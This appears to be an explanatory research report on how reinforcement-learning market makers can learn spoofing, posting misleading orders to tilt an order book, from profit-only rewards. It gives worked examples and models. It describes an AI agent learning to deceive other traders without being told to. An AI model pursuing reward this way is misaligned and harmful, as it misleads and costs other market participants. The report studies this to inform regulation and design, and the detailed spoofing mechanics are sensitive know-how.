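# Quote-Based Market Manipulation by Reinforcement-Learning Market Makers

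## Order books, market makers and learning agents

Market makers keep offers to buy and sell open at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Computer programs now do much of this work, and researchers train some of them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that were rewarded. Other traders watch a market maker's offers and react to them, so a program rewarded for profit can learn to post offers to provoke these reactions. If the offers mislead other traders about supply or demand, this is quote-based manipulation, even though nobody programmed the agent to do it.

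In this report, "automated market maker" means only a program that quotes in an order book. Blockchain developers use the phrase differently, for a pool of tokens that prices trades by a formula.

### A small order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. It waits in the limit order book, the list of all such offers, until another trader takes it, its owner cancels it or it expires. A market order is an order to trade at once at the best available price. Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, use a book with these volumes as their example:

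| Price | Units to buy (bids) | Units to sell (asks) |
|---|---|---|
| 101.00 | | 12 |
| 100.50 | | 13 |
| 100.25 | | |
| 100.00 | 35 | |
| 99.75 | 3 | |
| 99.50 | 11 | |

The best bid is 100.00 and the best ask is 100.50, so the quoted spread (the gap between them) is 0.50 and the mid-price (halfway between them) is 100.25. Volume imbalance is the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by their sum. Here it is (35 − 13) / (35 + 13), or 0.46, so the book is buy-heavy. A value near zero means the book is neutral, and a clearly negative value means it is sell-heavy.

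Suppose a trader now posts a limit order to buy 5 units at 100.00. The exchange puts it behind the 35 units already at that price, because orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. A market order to sell 38 units then takes the 35 units in front and 3 of the trader's 5, leaving the last 2 at the head of the queue. Volume at the best bid has dropped from 40 to 2, and the imbalance has fallen from 0.51 to −0.73 without any change on the ask side. A market order to sell 45 units would have taken all 40 units at 100.00 and the 3 at 99.75, and sold its last 2 units at 99.50.

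The trader could have bid 100.25 instead and been ahead of everyone, but would have paid more. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) points out that fill probability, the chance that a limit order trades within a given time, depends on both the order's price level and its place in the queue.

### What a market maker earns and what it risks

A market maker with 100 units on each side of this book, at 100.00 and 100.50, earns 50 if both orders trade. That is half the spread, 0.25, on each unit bought or sold. Quotes further from the mid-price earn more per trade but trade less often. In Spooner and colleagues' example, a bid at 99.50 and an ask at 101.00 would earn 150 on the same volume.

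A market maker takes on inventory risk when only one side of its quotes trades. If it buys 100 units at 100.00 and the mid-price then falls from 100.25 to 99.00, it gains 25 from the half-spread but loses 125 from the fall. A market maker that has sold units it does not own also faces this risk, because it loses when the price rises.

Market makers also face adverse selection, which means their quotes are more likely to be filled when the trade is bad for them. In the model of Colliard et al. (2025), a client is more likely to buy when the asset is worth more, so the market maker tends to sell when it would have done better to keep the asset. Market makers can quote tighter spreads when better forecasts reduce adverse selection, according to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets supervisor.

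Both risks give an honest market maker reasons to move its quotes. One that has bought too much lowers its bid and its ask together, which makes its next trade more likely to be a sale. One that expects the price to rise does the opposite. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, work out a one-step case of the second kind of adjustment. Let trades reach an order posted at distance $\delta$ from the mid-price at the rate $\lambda e^{-k\delta}$, where $\lambda$ is the flow of incoming orders and $k$ measures how quickly fills dry up with distance. Let $b$ be the expected rise in the price and $\xi$ the amount by which a fill moves the price against the market maker. The expected profit from the bid is then

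$$\lambda e^{-k\delta}(\delta + b - \xi).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best bid distance of $1/k - b + \xi$. The sign of $b$ flips for the ask, so the best ask distance is $1/k + b + \xi$.

With $k = 1.5$ and neither drift nor price impact, each quote is 0.67 from the mid-price. If the market maker expects the price to rise by 0.2, it moves its bid in to 0.47 from the mid-price and its ask out to 0.87. It now prefers buying to selling, and its quotes reflect that preference.

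Each new forecast also makes the old quotes outdated, and if a market maker leaves its ask unchanged after good news, other traders can profit by buying at the old price. AFM's 2023 news item *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* describes major trading firms that use models to continuously re-estimate an instrument's value, then change or cancel their orders. A market maker that revises two quotes many times for every trade will cancel most of what it posts, so a high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

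### How an agent learns to quote

Most machine learning in trading is supervised. A model learns from many past situations to predict the price that follows, and a programmer decides what to do with the prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model itself learns which action to take. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the full report on the supervisor's 2022 investigation, gives the example of a market maker whose model has found that a buy order at the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs in a given state of the book, so it places one there. The programmer listed the possible actions but did not know which one the model would choose.

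The agent of Cheridito and Weiss serves to introduce the vocabulary. Its **state** is what it observes at a given moment: the best prices, the volumes at the first few levels, recent order flow, its own inventory and the queue positions of its own orders. Its **action** is a division of up to $M$ units among market orders, limit orders at several levels on either side, and staying out. Its **reward** for each step is, in slightly simplified notation,

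$$r = \frac{1}{M}\left(\Delta W - \varphi\,|Q|\right),$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the agent's wealth, with inventory valued at the mid-price, and $Q$ is the inventory it holds after the step. The weight $\varphi$ is the agent's inventory aversion. Raising it gives steadier profits and lower ones on average.

Designers penalise inventory in different ways. Yang and Xu square the inventory and multiply it by 0.0001, so the penalty per step is 0.01 for 10 units and 0.25 for 50, with a heavier penalty for whatever is left at the end. Spooner and colleagues found that rewarding plain profit often made learning unstable. Their preferred reward deducts part of any gain from price moves on inventory but counts losses in full, which encourages the agent to earn the spread rather than speculate. All of these formulas include only the agent's own money and holdings, with no term for whether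 a quote misled anyone.

A **discount factor**, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Yang and Xu use 0.999 over 200 steps, so a reward at the end still counts for about 82% of an immediate one. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away would count for half a percent, and the agent would have almost no reason to post an order now for a benefit that far off.

The **policy** is the rule the agent ends up with, which says what to do in each state. Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to arrive at a policy, and Colliard et al. chose it for their market makers because so much of reinforcement learning builds on it. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, an estimate of all the discounted reward that will follow from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing well afterwards. (This $Q$ is unrelated to the inventory above.) After each step it corrects the number:

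$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

For example, an agent that is 5 units long in a buy-heavy book might post a sell order at the best ask. If its current estimate for that choice is 1.00, the step earns 0.50, and the best estimate in the next state is 1.20, then with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is about 1.07. This makes the agent slightly more likely to do the same next time. It occasionally tries another action at random, because otherwise it would never learn what the alternatives earn.

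A table of this kind becomes unmanageable once the state includes a whole order book. Cheridito and Weiss instead use two neural networks, one for the policy and another that estimates how good a state is, which makes learning more stable. In either design, a single estimate combines profit from every source, including the spread, lucky price moves and changes that the order caused in other people's trading.

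### Replay, simulation and the live market

Whether an agent can discover that last source of profit depends on where it trains. Spooner and colleagues rebuilt the order book from eight months of 2010 data on ten securities and let their agent place orders in the replay. Its orders could not affect the market, and they argue that the effect would have been negligible because the orders were small. That is reasonable for measuring spread income, but a study of manipulation needs to observe how other traders respond to the agent, and the traders in a replay do what they did in 2010 whatever the agent posts.

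A reactive simulator replaces the historical recording with artificial traders who respond to the agent. Cheridito and Weiss built theirs partly because historical tests miss these responses. Some of their simulated traders act at random, some respond to the current volume imbalance, and some follow a weighted average of past imbalance. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also includes agents that read the order book before they trade. Separate evidence is needed to establish how, and how strongly, real traders respond to imbalance.

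A simulator can also respond to some of an agent's actions but not others. In Yang and Xu's environment, completed trades move the price, but displayed orders that nobody takes do not. An agent trained there can learn how its trades affect the market, but not how its unfilled quotes do. The phrase "trained with market impact" therefore doesn't make clear whether the simulator included the impact of trades, unfilled quotes or both.

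An agent that keeps learning after release trades with real people and firms in the live market, and it loses real money when its experiments fail. It can also learn that other traders respond to it in ways no simulator included.

### Three ways to manipulate a price

Information-based manipulation works through false or misleading news. For example, a trader buys shares, spreads an invented takeover rumour and sells to people who believe it. Such news can move prices sharply. According to the AFM, in April 2025 a false post about a tariff pause, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, preceded a swing in the S&P 500 from −4.7% to +3.4% within minutes. The AFM does not claim that the post's author traded on it.

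Trade-based manipulation uses actual purchases or sales to move the price and profit from later trades. In the book above, a trader who already holds 200 units could buy the 13 on offer at 100.50. The best ask would rise to 101.00 and the mid-price by 0.25. The trader could then sell the 200 units to buyers who believe the rise reflects good news.

In quote-based manipulation, a trader places limit orders that mislead others about supply or demand, to get better terms on the opposite side. Suppose a trader wants to sell 50 units and offers them at 100.50. The best ask now holds 63 units against 35 at the best bid, an imbalance of −0.29, which is unfavorable to a seller. The trader then adds an order to buy 200 units at 100.00, behind the 35 already waiting, and the imbalance becomes +0.58. If other traders read this as demand and buy, the 50 units sell, and the trader cancels the order for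 200.

This is spoofing, the form in which the trader prefers that the misleading order not fill. In round-trip manipulation, the trader prefers that it does fill, because the tilted book then makes the position quicker to unwind. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what makes spoofing attractive to a trader. The legal tests do not follow these definitions exactly.

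### How far trading firms have gone

In 2022 the AFM found that 80% to 100% of the equity and futures algorithms at the firms it surveyed used machine learning. None of the firms were using reinforcement learning, though several expected that to change. The sample was small, and the AFM warned that the findings did not represent high-frequency trading in general.

More recent evidence is thin. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, ran two surveys for a March 2025 report. Among 184 industry respondents, 7.6% (about 14) named algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading or market making as a current or near-term use of AI. Among 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies, 63.3% named algorithmic trading. A regulator could answer yes on the basis of a single firm in its jurisdiction, which may explain the gap. Both percentages cover all kinds of AI, so neither measures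 the use of reinforcement learning specifically.

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry standards body FMSB, draws on discussions with FMSB members. It reports that AI mostly supplies forecasts and other inputs to larger trading systems, under human supervision and with separate limits on orders. In one of its illustrative case studies, a currency dealer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it shows clients. In another, two firms run reinforcement-learning market makers in corporate bonds. FMSB does not present these as actual deployments, and it reports that more autonomous, adaptive systems are not currently observed in market-facing use. The AFM similarly reported in April 2026 that market makers use self-learning models to forecast prices and order flow, but that fully autonomous trading agents are not widespread.

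FMSB's account comes from the firms that run the systems, and those firms have little reason to describe a profitable quoting method in public. It is not publicly known how many of them, if any, let a reinforcement learner choose its own quotes in a live order book. There is also no public set of order records from such an agent that an outsider could check for manipulation.

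## How a displayed order changes what other traders do

A limit order can influence other traders as soon as it appears in the order book, even if it is never filled. Traders use the waiting orders to judge where the price will go next, so a large new order can change what they do.

### From a large order to a quicker sale

In the earlier example, the spoofer offers 50 units at 100.50, behind 13 already in the queue, and then adds an order to buy 200 units at 100.00. Some traders who were waiting to buy at 100.00 now pay 100.50 because they expect the price to rise. Others who were about to sell at once hold back.

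The buyers' market orders take the 13 units in front and then the trader's 50. The best ask is now 101.00 and the mid-price has risen by 0.25, although nobody has sold to the trader's order for 200 units. The trader cancels that order. Selling the 50 units immediately would have brought at most 100.00 each, so the trader is better off by at least 0.50 a unit.

The trader risks buying more of what it is trying to sell, because a market order to sell more than the 35 units already bid for at 100.00 would start to fill the trader's order for 200.

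To measure this effect, researchers sort order books by volume imbalance, $\omega = (V^b - V^a)/(V^b + V^a)$, where $V^b$ is the volume at the best bid and $V^a$ is the volume at the best ask. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) calls a book buy-heavy when $\omega$ is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. An imbalance above 1/3 means the best bid holds more than twice as much volume as the best ask. In the example, the trader could have made the book buy-heavy by adding 92 units to the bid instead of 200.

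### Order flow on Nasdaq

García Arenas measured how trading varies with imbalance in six Nasdaq stocks during April 2023, leaving out the first and last 15 minutes of each day. The table gives results for four of them. The fill probability is the chance that a sell limit order at the best ask fills within half a second.

| Stock | Buy market orders per second: sell-heavy | neutral | buy-heavy | Fill probability: sell-heavy | neutral | buy-heavy |
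|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 | 0.0449 | 0.0579 | 0.0928 |
| Amazon | 0.067 | 0.168 | 0.447 | 0.0451 | 0.0566 | 0.0933 |
| Cisco | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.0040 | 0.0060 | 0.0198 |
| Tesla | 0.532 | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.1459 | 0.1517 | 0.1876 |

In Apple stock, buy market orders arrive almost nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one, and a sell limit order is about twice as likely to fill. A buy limit order is more likely to fill in a sell-heavy book, where it fills within half a second with probability 0.1121, compared with 0.0518 in a buy-heavy book.

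The size of the effect varies widely between stocks. In Cisco the fill probability rises about fivefold between a sell-heavy and a buy-heavy book, but from a very low base, and in Tesla it rises by less than a third. Over five seconds the relative differences shrink because orders have more time to fill anyway. Apple's probability goes from 44% to 58%, and Tesla's from 61% to 67%. A trader who starts from a neutral book gains less, because these comparisons start from a sell-heavy one. In Apple, moving from neutral to buy-heavy raises the half-second probability from 5.8% to 9.3%.

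These figures describe what usually happens in tilted books, but they don't show what happens when one trader tilts the book on purpose. Good news about Apple would bring in both more bids and more buy market orders, even if no buyer ever looked at the bids. A trader who adds a large bid without news behind it would get only the part of the effect that comes from other traders reacting to the book.

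Queue length is a second reason for caution. García Arenas estimates fill probabilities under time priority, so an order has to wait for those ahead of it. A book is often buy-heavy because few shares are left at the best ask, and a new sell order then has few others ahead of it. A spoofer who adds 200 units to the bid doesn't shorten the queue at the ask.

Buy market orders in Tesla are more frequent when the book is buy-heavy, but they are much smaller, averaging 27 shares against 132 when it is sell-heavy. Multiplying frequency by size shows that fewer shares are bought per second in a buy-heavy book, about 21 against 70 in a sell-heavy one. The same is true of Microsoft, although the thesis states that more buying takes place in buy-heavy books overall. Tesla sell orders still fill faster when the book is buy-heavy, most likely because the queue is shorter.

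The Nasdaq tables therefore show that imbalance predicts fills, which gives a trader a reason to want an imbalanced book. They probably overstate how much one misleading order would achieve. Measuring that effect would require comparing the moments after such an order with similar moments without one.

### Why traders react to the book

Other evidence also suggests that traders act on imbalance. Algorithms at the Dutch firms that the AFM surveyed used between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and volume imbalance was one of the most important, as García Arenas notes. *High-Frequency Trading Strategies*, a paper in *Management Science*, examined the imbalance just before each order, cancellation and trade. Its results suggest that fast traders post limit orders on the fuller side of the book and send market orders against the emptier side. In a buy-heavy book, that means they add bids and also buy what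 is left at the best ask, which is what a spoofer with something to sell needs.

Their behaviour makes sense if imbalance carries information. García Arenas explains why it would by combining Lawrence Glosten's work on markets where some traders know more than others with the fact that exchanges only allow prices in fixed steps, called ticks. Suppose the tick is 0.50, the best bid is 100.00, the best offer is 100.50, and well-informed traders raise their estimate of the asset's value from 100.25 to 100.40. They can't bid 100.15 because the exchange doesn't allow that price. But buying at 100.00 is now a better bargain and selling at 100.50 a worse one, so bids accumulate and offers disappear, which changes the imbalance before either price moves.

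Other traders can therefore treat a lopsided book as information. When a large sell order arrives at the best ask and the bids do not grow to match, they tend to react as they would to bad news about the asset. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe a slightly different inference, in which traders take one-sided pressure as a sign that more investors now want to buy than to sell, or the reverse. Traders can make this inference without a view on the asset's true value, because it concerns only who will trade next. In both accounts, reacting is profitable on average because most large orders are genuine.

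Spoofers benefit from this average without contributing to it. Each misleading order makes imbalance a slightly worse guide to value for everyone who uses it. In *Spoofing and its Regulation* (2022), Glosten and two legal scholars, Fox and Guan, use the economics of order books to conclude that spoofing is socially undesirable.

### Why spoofing keeps working

Traders may not learn to ignore orders that are repeatedly cancelled, even when everyone knows that spoofers exist. Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) show why in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*. In their model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a market maker quotes prices to a series of traders. A share $\alpha$ of the traders know the asset's value. The rest buy or sell for other reasons, and some of them cancel their orders because their circumstances change.

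A spoofer who wants to buy places a sell order, cancels it and then buys. The market maker can't tell whether the cancelled order was sincere. A sincere sell order would lower its estimate of the asset's value from 0 to $-\alpha$, since the seller may know that the asset is worth −1. A spoofer's sell order conceals a buyer, so if the market maker could recognise it, its estimate would rise to $+\alpha$. If spoofers are responsible for a fraction $m$ of cancelled sell orders, the market maker's best estimate is the weighted average:

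$$-\alpha(1-m) + \alpha m = -\alpha(1-2m).$$

Suppose a fifth of traders are informed ($\alpha = 0.2$). Without spoofers, a cancelled sell order lowers the estimate to −0.20. If a quarter of cancelled sell orders come from spoofers, a cancellation still lowers the estimate to −0.10, and the spoofer buys at a discount. Spoofing becomes less profitable as more people do it. It fails if nobody cancels for honest reasons, because the market maker then knows that every cancelled order came from a spoofer.

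Williams and Skrzypacz then let traders choose whether to spoof, given a chance of being caught and fined. Spoofing is most common in their model when the share of informed traders is moderate. With few informed traders, orders contain little information and hardly move the price. With many, a sell order followed by a purchase looks suspicious, because an informed trader would have no sincere reason to change sides. Spoofing also increases with the rate of honest cancellation. High-frequency market makers constantly cancel orders for the legitimate reasons described earlier, and in this model those cancellations make the market easier to spoof.

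The model uses market orders that traders can withdraw, because models with limit orders become too complicated to solve on paper. In the model, the price moves after the spoofer cancels, whereas in a real order book the misleading order has its effect while it is waiting, and traders can watch its size and position. Williams and Skrzypacz expect the same forces to operate in real order books, but they have not proved it.

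*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studies the question with simulated traders in a full order book. Some traders ignore the book and choose a price by starting from their own noisy estimate of the asset's value and adding a random margin, so a spoofer can't mislead them. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, then choose the price with the best expected result. False orders can mislead these traders by distorting their estimates.

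The spoofer in the simulation keeps a large buy order one tick below the best bid. In one illustration, the best bid is 3 shares at 101.01, the best offer is 8 shares at 101.03, and the spoofer's order is 200 shares at 101.00. The imbalance formula counts only the shares at the best bid and offer and gives −0.45, so the book appears sell-heavy despite the spoofer's order. A supervisor who monitored only the best prices would miss this form of spoofing, as would a designer who tested an agent only for its effect on $\omega$.

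Wang and colleagues simulated hundreds of combinations of the two kinds of trader and looked for stable ones, in which no trader would do better by switching to another available strategy. Across a range of markets without a spoofer, traders preferred to learn from the book. As a result, prices followed the asset's value more closely and the traders gained more in total. Adding the spoofer moved prices in the intended direction. When the traders could choose again, fewer of them learned from the book, but some still did. Their total gains were lower than without spoofing.

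The market stays vulnerable because individual traders still benefit from using the order book even when some of its information is false, since ignoring the book means losing the true information too. This result holds only for the strategies the researchers supplied, and a more sophisticated reader of the book might resist spoofing better. The simulation shows cause and effect more clearly than the Nasdaq data because the researchers could run the same market with and without the spoofer, but they also wrote the rules by which the simulated traders react.

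### Who loses, and how much

The trader who responds to the false signal is the first to lose money. In the example, someone rushes to pay 100.50 because of demand that disappears a moment later. People who never reacted can lose money too. In the model of Williams and Skrzypacz, spoofing makes orders less informative, so the market maker knows less about the asset and charges a wider spread to protect itself. Prices also move away from the asset's value and back again, which raises volatility.

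Researchers can test these predictions only with order records that track individual traders, which few exchanges release. The earliest evidence comes from *Manipulative Orders in Korea Stock Exchange* (Park, Lee and Jang, 2004), which classified about 1% of all orders as manipulative, mostly buy orders. These orders were more common in cheap, small, volatile and heavily traded stocks. Stocks with more of them had lower execution rates and greater volatility. The manipulators earned about 2.5% more on their investment than they would have from normal trading.

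A change in the exchange's rules was closer to an experiment. The exchange had been publishing the total volume of waiting orders, so a trader could inflate the total with orders so far from the market that they were unlikely to trade. In January 2002 it stopped publishing the total and showed ten price levels instead. Park and colleagues found that manipulative orders became less common and had less effect, though they remained profitable. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used complete order records that identified individual accounts and found that spoofing fell drastically after the rule change.

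This is good evidence that Korean spoofers were exploiting what other traders could see. The Korean results on volatility and execution rates are weaker evidence that spoofing caused harm, because spoofers may prefer stocks that are already volatile. The evidence from the rule change is less open to this objection, although other market conditions may have changed around the same time.

In Taiwan's index futures market, *Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors* (2019) found that both institutions and individuals spoofed profitably. Prices rose after spoof orders to buy and fell after spoof orders to sell. Volume, volatility and spreads also increased afterwards. This timing supports the idea that displayed orders change what other traders do, but the spoofers were also more active when volume and volatility were already high, so some of these changes might have happened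 without the spoofing.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, tried hardest to separate cause from correlation. Their data cover 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, with a code identifying each trader. They looked for cases where a trader posts a genuine order and, within one second, a larger order on the other side at a price better than the current best. They counted a case as attempted manipulation only if the trader cancelled the larger order within a second of the genuine one trading or being withdrawn, and did not trade in the larger order's direction during the second in which it appeared. The average stock had 128 such attempts a day, and the genuine order traded in 5 of them.

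To measure the effect of spoofing, one would need to compare the success rate of about 4% with how often the same genuine orders would have traded without the misleading ones.

Brogaard and colleagues first compared days with more and less successful spoofing in the same stock. They then studied what happened after the SEC, the US securities regulator, announced that it was pursuing people for market manipulation. About 46% of the companies also had shares listed in the United States, where the SEC's cases posed a greater legal threat. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing in those stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to stocks listed only in Canada. If the announcements affected the market only by discouraging spoofers, the drop in spoofing caused the accompanying changes in market quality. The table shows the estimated change in market quality for a one-standard-deviation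 increase in successful spoofing.

| Measure | Simple association | Estimate using SEC announcements |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute volatility | +3.45% | +12.33% |
| Quoted spread | −2.70% | no clear effect |
| Effective spread | +27.81% | +65% |
| Realized spread | +13.05% | +33% |
| Pricing error | +8.65% | +26% |

The effective spread is twice the distance between a trade's price and the mid-price at the time, so it reflects what people paid to trade. The realized spread instead uses the mid-price five minutes later and approximates what the liquidity provider kept. Pricing error measures how much trade prices differ from an estimate of the efficient price.

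The studies therefore appear to disagree about spreads. Williams and Skrzypacz predict wider spreads, and the Taiwanese study found them. Brogaard and colleagues found much higher trading costs but no increase in the gap between the best quotes. Part of the reason is that they count a misleading buy order as spoofing only if its price is above the previous best bid, and such an order narrows the quoted spread while it is in the book. Market makers who suspect manipulation may widen their quotes at the same time, and the two effects can cancel out. The effective spread matters more to an ordinary investor, and both methods show it rising.

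The causal estimates assume that the 12 announcements affected trading only by reducing spoofing, which nobody can test directly. The announcements concerned stock price manipulation in general. In one example from Brogaard and colleagues, four people were charged with inflating the share prices of two very small companies. Such news could also discourage other kinds of manipulation or change how honest traders behave in the stocks with a US listing, and the estimates would attribute those effects to spoofing. The estimates are also two to four times as large as the simple associations, and they scale up a modest fall in spoofing to a full standard deviation. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than a specific figure such as 65%.

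To check whether they had mislabelled ordinary market making, Brogaard and colleagues measured two-sided quoting separately and found that it was associated with better market quality. Their definition is deliberately strict and will miss many cases. It counts only misleading orders that the trader cancelled, so the study offers no evidence about round-trip manipulation, in which a trader's misleading order fills and the trader then unwinds the position at a profit.

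## How a profit-seeking learner arrives at manipulation

The spoofers in those studies chose to mislead other traders. Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García Arenas asked whether a market maker's learning algorithm could come to do the same without anyone intending it. They built a mathematical model of one market maker in a limit order book, the latest version of which is in García Arenas's thesis. The model describes the problem a learning algorithm has to solve without specifying the algorithm. They work out the most profitable strategy, reasoning that any algorithm that learns well enough will eventually find it.

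### The model

Trading takes place in steps of half a second, one second or five seconds. At the start of each step the market maker knows whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy, and how many units it holds. If it can hold at most five units long or short, there are only 33 possible states. It then chooses one of seven actions:

- post a limit order to buy one unit at the best bid
- post a limit order to sell one unit at the best ask
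- post a large limit order to buy at the best bid, and cancel it before the next step
- post a large limit order to sell at the best ask, and cancel it before the next step
- buy one unit with a market order
- sell one unit with a market order
- do nothing

García Arenas argues that none of these is manipulative on its own, because a large order brings no advantage until a later action uses it.

The reward for each step is the change in the market maker's wealth minus $\alpha q^2$, where $q$ is its inventory after the step and $\alpha$ is its inventory aversion. (Here $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the learning rate or the share of informed traders in earlier formulas.) Let $\vartheta$ be the quoted spread and $p^b_\omega$ the fill probability of a buy limit order when the book is in regime $\omega$. The expected reward for posting a buy limit order is then

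$$p^b_\omega\,\frac{\vartheta}{2}-\alpha\left[p^b_\omega (q+1)^2+(1-p^b_\omega)\,q^2\right].$$

The formula for a sell limit order uses the sell order's fill probability $p^a_\omega$ and replaces $q+1$ with $q-1$. A market order always trades and costs half the spread.

The large orders have the same expected reward as the small ones, because García Arenas assumes that at most one unit of a large order fills. An agent that maximized only its immediate reward would have no reason to prefer them. Large and small orders differ only in their effect on the book. After a large buy order, the next book is buy-heavy with probability $1-\kappa$, and neutral or sell-heavy with probability $\kappa/2$ each. A large sell order makes the next book sell-heavy in the same way. After any of the other five actions, the book moves between regimes with the probabilities he estimated from Nasdaq data.

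The large order is no longer in the book by the next step, so the tilt has to outlast it. García Arenas expects the tilt to last because other traders add orders to the fuller side of the book and need time to react to changes.

### A two-step example

These are his estimates for Amazon at half-second steps:

| Probability of a fill within half a second | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
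| Sell limit order at the best ask | 0.0451 | 0.0566 | 0.0933 |
| Buy limit order at the best bid | 0.0863 | 0.0566 | 0.0479 |

Suppose the agent is long one share, the book is sell-heavy, and two steps remain. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting or inventory penalty, an untouched book stays sell-heavy, and a large order always tilts the next book. Each fill earns half the spread, so expected income, measured in half-spreads, is the sum of two fill probabilities. This arithmetic is this report's own, not the thesis's.

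| Actions | Expected income | Expected final inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, then sell | 0.0451 + 0.0451 = 0.0902 | 0.91 |
| Small buy, then sell | 0.0863 + 0.0451 = 0.1314 | 1.04 |
| Buy, then buy | 0.0863 + 0.0863 = 0.1726 | 1.17 |
| Large buy, then sell | 0.0863 + 0.0933 = 0.1796 | 0.99 |

The large buy followed by a sale earns the most, about twice as much as selling twice, and leaves expected inventory almost unchanged. The large order earns no more than a small one. The extra income comes a step later, when the sell order has a fill probability of 0.0933 instead of 0.0451. A Q-learning agent would learn this because its update includes the value of the next state, and sell orders are more likely to fill when the book is buy-heavy.

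The first number in the last row is too high. It assumes that a buy order fills with probability 0.0863, as it would in an untouched sell-heavy book, but the agent's large order makes the book buy-heavy as soon as it appears, and fewer traders then sell. With the buy-heavy probability of 0.0479, the total falls to 0.1412. This is still more than 50% higher than for selling twice, but well below buying twice and only slightly above a small buy followed by a sale.

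The model uses the more favourable timing. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) state that changes in fill probabilities take effect only at the next step. García Arenas is not quite consistent about this. He justifies the one-unit limit on fills partly by noting that few sell market orders arrive once the large buy order has tilted the book, yet he gives that order the fill probability of the untilted book.

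Two steps are too few to tell whether the correction removes the incentive, so this report also calculates earnings over a long run, using Amazon's estimated movements between regimes and still no inventory penalty or limit. An agent that never posts large orders does best by buying in sell-heavy books and selling in buy-heavy ones, and earns 0.0757 half-spreads per step. With the model's timing, an agent that tilts the book back and forth earns 0.0898, or 19% more. With the corrected timing, the best strategy leaves sell-heavy books alone, posts a large buy order when the book is neutral, and then sells. It earns 0.0809, or 7% more than the agent that never posts large orders. On these numbers, the incentive survives the correction but is much weaker and appears in different states.

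### Which actions the agent chooses, and when

García Arenas proves that as a long agent's inventory aversion $\alpha$ rises from zero, its best action changes in a fixed order, from a small buy order to a large buy order, then a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell. Four cutoffs, $\alpha_0 \le \alpha_1 \le \alpha_2 \le \alpha_3$, separate the five ranges of $\alpha$. The cutoffs differ from state to state, and some ranges can be empty. For a short agent, the order is the same with buying and selling swapped.

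An agent with almost no inventory aversion collects half-spreads on whichever side of the book is more profitable, even if its position grows. An agent with very high inventory aversion pays the spread to close its position immediately. Doing nothing is never best for an agent with a position, because a limit order that would reduce the position costs nothing to post and might earn half the spread.

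Manipulation here means two actions in sequence. A long agent manipulates if it posts a large buy order that makes the book buy-heavy and, at the next step, posts a sell limit order of either size. A short agent manipulates if it posts a large sell order that makes the book sell-heavy and, at the next step, posts a buy limit order. The definition excludes agents with no inventory because they have no clear aim to buy or sell.

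For a long agent whose large order does not fill, the sequence is optimal when $\alpha$ lies in the range

$$\max\{0,\ \alpha_0(\omega,q),\ \alpha_1(BH,q)\}\;<\;\alpha\;<\;\min\{\alpha_1(\omega,q),\ \alpha_3(BH,q)\},$$

where $BH$ stands for a buy-heavy book. The agent has to be tolerant enough to post a large buy order now, although it might fill. It also has to be averse enough to want to sell once the book has tilted, but not so averse that it sells with a market order. If the large order does fill, the agent has one more unit at the next step, so $q+1$ replaces $q$ in the two buy-heavy cutoffs. There is also a level of aversion above which manipulation is never optimal in any state, which gives designers a possible safeguard.

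The definition infers the agent's intent from its inventory, which is a weak guide when $\alpha$ is close to zero. A nearly indifferent agent that is long one share has little reason to sell, and may buy in a sell-heavy book because buy orders fill well there. Order size is better evidence. In the model, a large buy order earns the same as a small one, so an agent that chooses the large order does so for the tilt.

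### The four conditions

The cutoffs are hard to calculate, because they depend on the value of every future state. García Arenas therefore looks for conditions on the market itself that guarantee a range of $\alpha$ in which manipulation is optimal. The starting point is the pattern described earlier from the Nasdaq data, in symbols:

$$p^a_{SH}<p^a_N<p^a_{BH}, \qquad p^b_{SH}>p^b_N>p^b_{BH}.$$

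**C1**, $p^b_{BH}<p^a_{BH}$, requires that a sell order be more likely to fill than a buy order in a buy-heavy book. Otherwise, a long agent might keep buying after the tilt and never complete the sequence.

**C2**, $p^a_{SH}<p^b_{SH}$, requires that a buy order be more likely to fill than a sell order in a sell-heavy book. This makes a long agent with low aversion willing to begin with a buy.

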